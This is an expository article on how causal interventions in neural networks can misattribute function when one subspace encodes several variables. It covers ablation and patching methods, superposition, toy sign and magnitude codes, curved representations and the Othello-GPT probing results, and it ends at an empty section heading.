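# How causal interventions misattribute function when one subspace serves several variables

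## What causal interventions measure, and how function is inferred from them

In neural network research, a causal intervention is an experiment in which a researcher changes part of a network's internal state while the network runs, leaves the rest alone, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Such experiments are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out and which parts carry out each step. Neural networks suit these experiments unusually well because researchers can read and overwrite every number inside them exactly. The experiments measure a change in output, but researchers usually want to know a part's function, such as holding the carry in an addition or the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They have to infer the function from the change, and this inference becomes unreliable when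 one part of the network holds several such variables at once.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as vectors and reason about them geometrically. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions by assigning weights to the current and earlier positions and writing a weighted mixture of their contents. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns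 the final vector into logits, which are scores for each token that could come next. A higher logit means the token is more probable. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can change on its own, such as an attention head, a whole layer's output or something finer. The finer components are usually directions. A direction is a unit vector v, and the value of an activation h along it is the dot product vᵀh. Several directions span a subspace. Directions and subspaces don't have to line up with individual neurons. A variable is a quantity that researchers hypothesize the network computes or stores.

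Interest in directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of it. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are represented this way; in the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, and the evidence still seems to fit this view. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list eleven studies with supporting examples and six with counterexamples, such as days of the week represented on a circle. Another counterexample is from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), who found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear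 Representations* that small recurrent networks can use a nonlinear code, in which the variables do not each have a separate linear subspace.

Whether a code counts as linear can also depend on how researchers define the variable. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a feature off the activations, separated white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis don't test it. The largest group in the survey treats it as a working assumption to justify using linear tools.

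### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation to remove the information it carries, then running the rest of the network. The usual methods differ in the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, chosen at random.

Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest ablation and probably the hardest to defend. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later parts of a network may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation preserves that offset by replacing the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes the information that varies across those inputs and keeps what they have in common, so the choice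 of reference inputs determines which information the experiment tests.

The replacement value can itself hurt performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion from spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later computation needed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value carries information that makes later layers treat the input as a different one, or gives them a combination that never arose in training. To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant that hurt performance least. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, on a sentence-completion task, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation. Most of the loss from the standard ablations on that task therefore came from the replacement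 value. Even the best constant may spoof a little, so the true share of deletion could be smaller still.

### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a model on a base input and replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a chosen source input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations hold many facts about the prompt, including that it is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component disturbs its part in all of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" disturbs only what differs between the two prompts, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the patched component deals with the landmark. The experiment cannot detect a component's role in handling what the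 two prompts share.

The result of an intervention can depend on which run is patched. Researchers often pair a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted one on which it doesn't. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a two-part circuit that the two tests can disagree completely. If the output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, noising A has no effect because B still works, but denoising A restores the behaviour fully. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence about a component's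 function unless the researcher already knows how the parts connect.

To measure the effect, researchers commonly use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one:

LD = logit(correct) − logit(wrong)

The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so a value of 3.5 means the network gives the correct answer about 33 times the probability of the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this metric partly because it can reveal components that make the correct answer less likely. Researchers often report a patch's effect as a fraction of the original difference. A patch that lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to zero has removed 100% of it, and the network then gives both answers equal probability. If a patch removes more than 100%, the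 wrong answer has become the more probable one.

A patch can also target a subspace. Let h_b and h_s be the activations of the same component on the base and source inputs, and let the columns of a matrix P be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. The patched activation is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Pᵀ gives the difference between the two activations in the subspace's coordinates, and P converts that difference back into a vector to add to the base activation. Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value. When P has a single column v, the formula becomes h_b + (vᵀh_s − vᵀh_b)v, the form used in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). When P spans the entire space, PPᵀ is the identity and the result is h_s. In every other case, the patch combines parts of activations from two runs, and there may be no input on which the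 unpatched network would produce the resulting vector.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Many authors use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching, but the term is most useful for a patch with a predicted result. The researcher specifies a causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables, and states which network component holds each variable. The researcher then uses the causal model to predict the output when one variable takes its source value and the others keep their base values.

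*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a toy network that computes "p and q" from two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ encodes p and h₂ encodes q. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace h₁ in the base with its value from the source. The causal model now has p true from the source and q true from the base, so it predicts "true". The network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which gives −0.26, so it outputs "false". The hypothesis fails, but the network does encode p separately from q, along the direction (0.94, 0.34), where the activation's value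 is x₁. Patching along that direction changes the hidden values to (0.60, 1.28), which gives 0.08, so the network outputs "true" as the causal model predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. The toy network has sixteen pairs of base and source. Swapping the direction (0.94, 0.34) succeeds on all sixteen (100% IIA). Swapping the neuron h₁ succeeds on fifteen (94%), although h₁ mixes the two variables. An IIA figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Here, a swap that did nothing would score 75%, because the causal model predicts no change in twelve of the sixteen cases.

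In a network of realistic size, nobody can read the right direction off the weights, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher fixes the causal model, a site in the network and the number of dimensions to use. DAS starts with some rotation of the activation space and uses the first few rotated axes to define P. It runs interchange interventions on many pairs of base and source, compares each output with the causal model's prediction, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, while the network's weights stay frozen. Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). For a causal model with one variable per pair, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

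That is a large gain, and it depends on dropping the assumption that particular neurons encode variables. But the training signal uses only the network's outputs. DAS keeps a subspace because swapping it produces the right answers, and the objective doesn't measure how the network computes its answers without an intervention.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Many disputes over these methods concern one worked example, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to supply the next word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour back from the output, patching one connection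 at a time, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads.

| Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Previous Token | word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to this position |
| Induction | second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John", and signal the repetition by this second route |
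| S-Inhibition | final "to" | pass the signal on, which steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | final "to" | write against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | final "to" | copy the name when the Name Movers are out of action |

The S-Inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, here "John") carry two variables: the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them with altered sentences in which one variable indicated the correct name and the other indicated the wrong one. Both variables had an effect, and the effect of position was larger.

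When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, taking the means from sentences with three unrelated names, 87% of the logit difference remained. Their account is good but incomplete, and they reported sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### From an effect to a function

An intervention directly supports an effect claim, that changing a part of the network changes the output. Papers often go on to make a content claim, that the part carries variable V, or a use claim, that the unmodified network uses the part to compute with V. These claims are easy to confuse, but in practice one can be true without the others. Zeroing an entire layer will ruin most outputs without showing which variables the layer carried. A direction can track V perfectly and still have no effect downstream.

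Claiming that an internal state represents something can require little evidence. On the least demanding concept of representation in *Use and usability* (2026), any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Claiming that a system uses the represented information requires more. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses its information about the city, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it does not, although the same map has an effect both times. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a part which represents something should be able to misrepresent it, and that this error may then help explain a wrong output.

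In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly limit what can be claimed about chatbot refusals. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting them changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer contains the refusal mechanism.

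Misattribution means inferring a content claim or a use claim from an effect claim without justification. A researcher may see an effect and assign the component a function it does not have (false credit), or see a weak or absent effect and deny a function it does have (missed function).

Geiger and colleagues nearly misattributed function to a subspace but caught the error themselves. They examined a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word ("taxi" and "car", for example). DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the individual words and found it with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace encoded both words, which together determine the relation, so swapping them also swapped the relation. Someone who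 stopped at the perfect score would have concluded that the network had already worked out the entailment at that point. The same check on the equality network gave a result at chance, about 51%, so the claim about equality there is much more secure.

An intervention can miss a component's function when other components compensate, as happens in the IOI circuit. The Name Mover heads do much of the copying in the intact network, but when Wang and colleagues knocked them all out at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers took over the copying. The small drop understates the heads' role in the intact network because it also depends on how the rest of the network responded (an interaction effect).

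## How one subspace can encode several variables

Geiger and colleagues found two words encoded in a subspace that had seemed to encode only the relation between them. Variables can share a subspace in different ways, which affects what a researcher can conclude from intervening on it. In linear superposition, each variable has its own direction, but the directions overlap, so projecting onto one also picks up some of the others. In a nonlinear code, at least one variable can't be recovered by projecting onto any direction.

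### Superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more variables than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small trained networks do this, and suggested it as a reason why single neurons in larger networks often respond to several unrelated things. In their model, variable i has a value fᵢ and a direction wᵢ, and the activation is a weighted sum:

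h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

If the directions have length one, projecting h onto wᵢ gives

wᵢᵀh = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢᵀwⱼ)fⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The first term is the desired value, and the rest is interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five directions in a plane, 72° apart. When two neighbouring variables both equal 1 and the others equal 0, projecting onto either variable's direction gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31.

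The large error of 31% comes from an extreme case with only two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lower bound on the overlap. Among d directions in m dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in absolute value. The bound is 0.61 for five directions in a plane, but only 0.034 for 7,680 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, though a trained network may not come close to it.

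Interference also depends on how often variables are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five variables into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the variables were usually nonzero, the networks represented the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each variable was zero 80% of the time, the networks represented four, in two pairs, with the variables in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

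How well the variables in an opposite pair can be recovered depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze one pair, h = f₁ − f₂, where each variable is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both variables are 1, because h is then 0, just as when both are 0. If each variable is active 5% of the time, this decoder explains about 95% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rarely the variables are active. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

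*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) says a variable is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to a chosen accuracy, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does. In both cases the network may encode the variables as a weighted sum, as in h = f₁ − f₂. Nonlinear superposition also includes codes that are not sums of the variables.

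### Why limited room favours sharing

A nonlinear decoder can work with fewer dimensions than a linear one. According to Shi and colleagues, a layer from which one linear map can read every combination of k active variables must have a width that grows almost as fast as k². With suitable directions and a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation, the width only needs to grow in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. These results concern what is possible in principle, and a network's next layer is a much weaker decoder than a search procedure. But they do show that when dimensions are scarce, codes that a projection can't read have an advantage.

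Attention heads are a natural place to look for such a shortage because they work in far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and the dot product of query and key determines the attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads of 8 or 16 dimensions to find the one of sixteen items that matched a query on two variables and output its label. Each variable was a list of independent numbers, and its rank was the length of the list.

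One method measured how many dimensions a head used for a variable by averaging the products of queries and keys over pairs that matched on that variable, averaging them again over pairs that didn't, and subtracting one average from the other. The other variable was held fixed, so the resulting matrix reflected only the variable of interest, and its rank gave the number of dimensions. When the ranks of the two variables added up to less than the head's dimension, the method recovered both correctly. When the sum exceeded the head's dimension, the head compressed the variables into shared dimensions, and parts of one interacted with parts of the other. For example, two variables of rank 5 cannot have separate subspaces in a head of 8 dimensions.

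The heads still solved the task with 99% accuracy, except for the 8-dimensional heads with continuous variables, which reached about 85%. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues think the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, probably makes the compression workable because it exaggerates the lead of the highest score. These results are good evidence that lack of room can cause sharing, but they come from isolated heads trained on artificial data. The researchers also applied the method to two language models and found interpretable subspaces, but did not determine how often heads in such models run out of room.

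Networks also share dimensions between related variables. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress twelve variables whose correlations formed a cycle, so that neighbours in the cycle tended to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks placed the variables around a circle, where the overlap between neighbours helped to reconstruct them. With six to ten, they placed the variables in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which need a ReLU to read. With twelve, each variable had its own axis. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated variables overlap because there are too few dimensions, from structural interference, where the overlap reflects a relation between the variables.

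### Two toy codes

Two small codes illustrate how interventions on shared subspaces behave and are simple enough to work through by hand. Each encodes two variables, A and B, which independently take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability.

The magnitude code stores both variables in one number, x = 3A + B. The sign of x gives A. To read B, a decoder has to find A, subtract 3A from x and take the sign of what remains, so B = sign(x − 3·sign(x)).

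| A | B | x = 3A + B | sign(x) | x − 3·sign(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |

As x falls from 4 to −4, B alternates between +1 and −1, so no single threshold on x separates B's two values. The best threshold classifies three of the four inputs correctly. The best linear prediction from x explains 90% of the variance in A and 10% of the variance in B. The code is a weighted sum of its variables, but recovering B requires a nonlinear step, so B is in nonlinear superposition.

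Elhage and colleagues described a similar code in an appendix. It packs two numbers a and b, both between 0 and 1, into t = (⌊Za⌋ + b)/Z, where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, a = 0.37 and b = 0.82, t is 0.382. The first decimal place holds a rounded version of a, and the later ones hold b. They doubted that networks use such schemes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and the steep steps that packing and unpacking require may be hard to learn by gradient descent. Their doubt still seems reasonable for large models, although Csordás and colleagues have since found a magnitude-based code in small recurrent networks.

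The sign code uses two axes, x = AB and y = A. Multiplying them gives xy = A²B = B, because A² is always 1.

| A | B | x = AB | y = A | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Here y encodes A directly, but no direction encodes B, and a linear prediction of B from x and y explains none of its variance. On its own, x carries no information about either variable. If x is +1, for example, A and B are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. But once A is known, x determines B exactly.

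In the magnitude code, switching B from −1 to +1 always raises x by 2. In the sign code, the same switch raises x by 2 when A is +1 and lowers it by 2 when A is −1, so no single displacement makes B positive for both values of A. The sign code uses two dimensions for two variables, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain it. A network might learn this code because the product AB is more useful for its task than B.

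### Curved codes

A network can also spread one quantity over several dimensions by placing its values along a curve. The simplest such curve is a circle, where an angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). If θ represents the time on a 24-hour clock, with midnight at 0° and noon at 180°, the first coordinate is positive from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., so it separates night from day. The second is positive from midnight to noon, so it separates morning from afternoon. Neither coordinate alone gives the hour. For example, cos θ has the same value at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. Different projections of the circle give different information about the time, and recovering the hour takes both coordinates and a nonlinear step.

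Text statistics can produce such curves. Prieto and colleagues found the months of the year arranged in a circle in a network trained only to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text. The correlations between those words already had a circular pattern. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts more complicated curves when more dimensions are available. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, coordinates along the highest-variance directions change slowly as the represented quantity changes, while coordinates along the other directions oscillate faster, so different pairs of directions show different curves.

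In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a language model uses a curved code. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can therefore predict a quantity well even when the quantity doesn't run along a straight line. It can also perform poorly on a variable that is present.

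The curvature lets some attention heads detect when a line is approaching its end. These heads compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which lies on its own curve. Each head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other by a particular offset, so the head's attention peaks when a particular number of characters remain. If both quantities lay on straight lines, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and their product would rise steadily without a peak. One head produced similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of heads with other offsets varied across that range, so the sum of the heads' outputs separated the two cases.

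Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found in this way may also hold unrelated variables. They thought this less likely for the character count, because it is active on most tokens and so leaves other variables little opportunity to share its subspace. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1-8B, where an ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variance. Language models also use curved codes to represent numbers in arithmetic.

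### A trained sign code in Othello-playing networks

The best-known trained example of something like the sign code is Othello-GPT, the network in which relabelling the stones made linear probes accurate. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white stones and capture lines of the opponent's stones. Li, Hopkins and colleagues described the network in *Emergent World Representations* (October 2022). They trained a transformer with 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

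Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, while the error rate of a probe with one hidden layer got as low as 1.7%. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The best linear probe was right just under 80% of the time, so it had learned little about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

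*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, September 2023) probed the same network for a different variable, namely whether a stone belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Variable | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white or empty | 98.7% |
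| Linear | mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The toy code explains these numbers. Let T be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let C be +1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one. The product CT is +1 when the stone belongs to the player about to move. With A = T and B = C, CT is x in the sign code. A linear probe can read it directly, but recovering the colour means multiplying by T, which only the nonlinear probe can do. These results don't settle whether the turn has its own single axis, like y in the toy code. But the activations must encode the turn in some form, because the colour and owner of a stone together determine whose turn it is.

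Othello's rules make this arrangement sensible. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's stones between the new stone and another of the player's own. A network that represents stones as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use the same rule for both players, instead of needing one version for black and another for white.

Interventions support the same reading. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and tried to flip one stone by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. This was about as good as the 0.12 from the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues, which adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. As evidence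 that doesn't depend on probes, Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. However, the network also has a way to find moves without the full board code, since late in games the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the full board did.

Later work has mostly confirmed the linear code. In October 2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reported it independently, even in a network with one layer. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that studies of chess-playing language models found the same pattern, in which linear probes succeeded for "mine" and "yours" but failed for white and black. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second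 copy. After the probe's directions were deleted, a new linear probe trained on what remained had an accuracy of 33%, down from 99.4%, which is chance for three classes. This rules out a second linear copy, but not a nonlinear one.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) made the most substantial revision in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. They showed that these directions can be built from a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a map between the residual stream and combinations of the two. A probe with this structure matched the 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters, and interventions based on it also left almost no errors. The directions for different squares are therefore related, and treating them as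 an unstructured list misses part of how the network encodes the board.

### How linearity depends on the choice of variables

Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues studied the same activations, and both were right about what they measured, because the activations encode colour nonlinearly and ownership linearly. Elhage and colleagues had noted in 2022 that whether a code is linear depends on the choice of variables. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

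Replacing B with AB gives every variable in the sign code its own axis, but no relabelling can do this for the magnitude code, because two binary variables cannot have separate directions in a single dimension. The only linear description of the magnitude code treats x as one variable with four values, which doesn't separate A from B. New labels also need evidence beyond a better probe score, since a researcher can invent variables to fit almost any code. For Othello-GPT, the interventions and the attention heads provide that evidence.

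A poor choice of variables can also hide an orderly mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues began their study of line breaks with probes and patching and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. Interchange interventions carry the same risk, because they test only the variables the researcher has named.

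## What ablating a shared subspace shows

A researcher can ablate a subspace without naming a variable, but must still choose the replacement value. When several variables share the subspace, this choice determines which of them the ablation removes.

### Ablating the magnitude code

In the magnitude code, x = 3A + B, a decoder reads A as sign(x) and B as sign(x − 3·sign(x)). If the decoder returns no answer when it has to take the sign of zero, setting x to zero leaves it with no answer for either variable. Mean ablation has the same result, because x averages zero over all four inputs.

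A researcher who wants to remove B and keep A can replace x with its mean over inputs that have the same A. For those inputs, x is either 3A + 1 or 3A − 1, and the mean is 3A. The decoder still reads A correctly but can't recover B.

Replacing x with its mean over inputs with the same B should, by the same reasoning, remove A and keep B. For a given B, x is either 3 + B or −3 + B, so the mean is B. If B is +1, x becomes 1, and the decoder reads A as +1, computes 1 − 3 = −2 and reads B as −1. If B is −1, it reads B as +1. The decoder therefore gets B wrong on every input.

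| Replacement for x | New value | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, or mean over all inputs | 0 | no answer | no answer |
| Mean over inputs with the same A | 3A | always | no answer |
| Mean over inputs with the same B | B | half the time | never |
| Value from a random input | ±2 or ±4 | half the time | half the time |
| Value from a random input with the same B | 3 + B or −3 + B | half the time | always |

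The decoder always gets B wrong because of spoofing. The code only uses the values ±2 and ±4, but the replacement produces +1 and −1, which the decoder misreads. Deletion can't explain the error, because the replacement values still identify B exactly, and random guessing would be right half the time.

If the network's task is to output B, this ablation lowers its accuracy from 100% to 0%. Copying x from another input with the same B randomizes A but leaves B correct every time. The decoder needs x to be a value that the code uses, whether or not that value carries the right A. A researcher who ran only the ablation might wrongly conclude that the network depends on A to output B.

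Ablation fails differently on the sign code, where x = AB and y = A. The average activation over inputs with the same B is (0, 0) for both values of B, so replacing activations with this average deletes B, even though the ablation is intended to preserve it. Zeroing only y also prevents the decoder from computing B = xy, although y alone carries no information about B. Copying both coordinates from another input with the same B also works here, but it only protects variables that the researcher has thought to match. Any other variable in the subspace changes along with A.

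### What each kind of ablation removes and adds

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the current input, and partial if it does. Averaging over inputs with the same A is partial. So is counterfactual ablation, which copies the activation from an altered version of the same input, such as an IOI sentence with different names. Because the altered sentence shares most of its words with the original, its activations conflict less with the rest of the network's state. Li and Janson therefore used counterfactual ablation as the reference. They ranked the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by importance on the IOI task under each total ablation, and compared those rankings with the reference ranking.

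| Ablation | What it removes | Damage it can add | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | the average output and everything that varies | later layers lose an offset they rely on | 0.590 |
| Mean | everything that varies across the task's inputs | the average may be a value no input produces | 0.825 |
| Resample | everything specific to the current input | information about a different input | 0.828 |
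| Optimal | everything specific to the current input | the least of the four, though perhaps not none | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other total ablation can do better, because resampling averages the loss over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Optimal ablation is therefore the best of the four for measuring how much a component matters. It doesn't help to separate variables, since a constant carries no information about any of them. In the magnitude code, no constant lets the decoder get either variable right more than half the time.

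The choice of replacement can also change how good an entire circuit appears. Li and Janson compared the hand-built IOI circuit with the best circuits found by a search algorithm. Under optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84–85% lower, which made the hand-built circuit look poor. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. Replacing everything outside one set of circuits with zeros preserved 33% of the model's predictions, while using resampled values preserved 3%. The 33% figure overstates how well the circuits work because zeroing also removed components that lower the predicted token's logit, and removing them can raise that logit above its level in the intact model.

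Mean ablation can fail to distinguish components that differ in importance. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied attention heads that emerge when language models are trained to reason. Mean-ablating these heads lowered benchmark performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating a set of heads from the base model. The paper relied on zero ablation instead, and treated a large drop only as evidence that the task needs the heads' complete output.

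Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take two matched inputs that differ in one variable, and let a and a′ be the component's activations on them. If m is their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a, then replacing a with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the other input's value. In the magnitude code, the formula gives zeroing x a dose of 1/3 or −1/3 for A, which is nearly neutral, but 3 or −3 for B. Zero ablation is therefore hard to interpret, because one replacement can remove one variable almost neutrally and push another far outside its normal range.

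Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and ablated the one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average but not for individual pairs of statements, because dividing by a small Δ gives a large dose. For 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the dose between −1 and +1. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron with different replacements can therefore measure effects of different sizes, because each replacement sets a dose that the researcher didn't choose.

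Part of the damage from ablation may come from the size of the change to the residual stream rather than from lost information. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. Mean-ablating a block adds a vector to the residual stream. They shuffled that vector's entries, which kept its size but destroyed its relation to what the block had computed, and compared the accuracy lost with the real and shuffled vectors on 50,000 images. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In two other classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the shuffled version, so the test can detect lost content.

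Removing individual MambaVision blocks did little damage (0.34 points on average), which limits how large a difference could be. Removing all blocks of one type caused a loss up to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing them separately, so single ablations understate how much the blocks matter together. Even so, an ablation without a control of equal size can't show how much of its effect comes from removing information.

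### The character-count ablation

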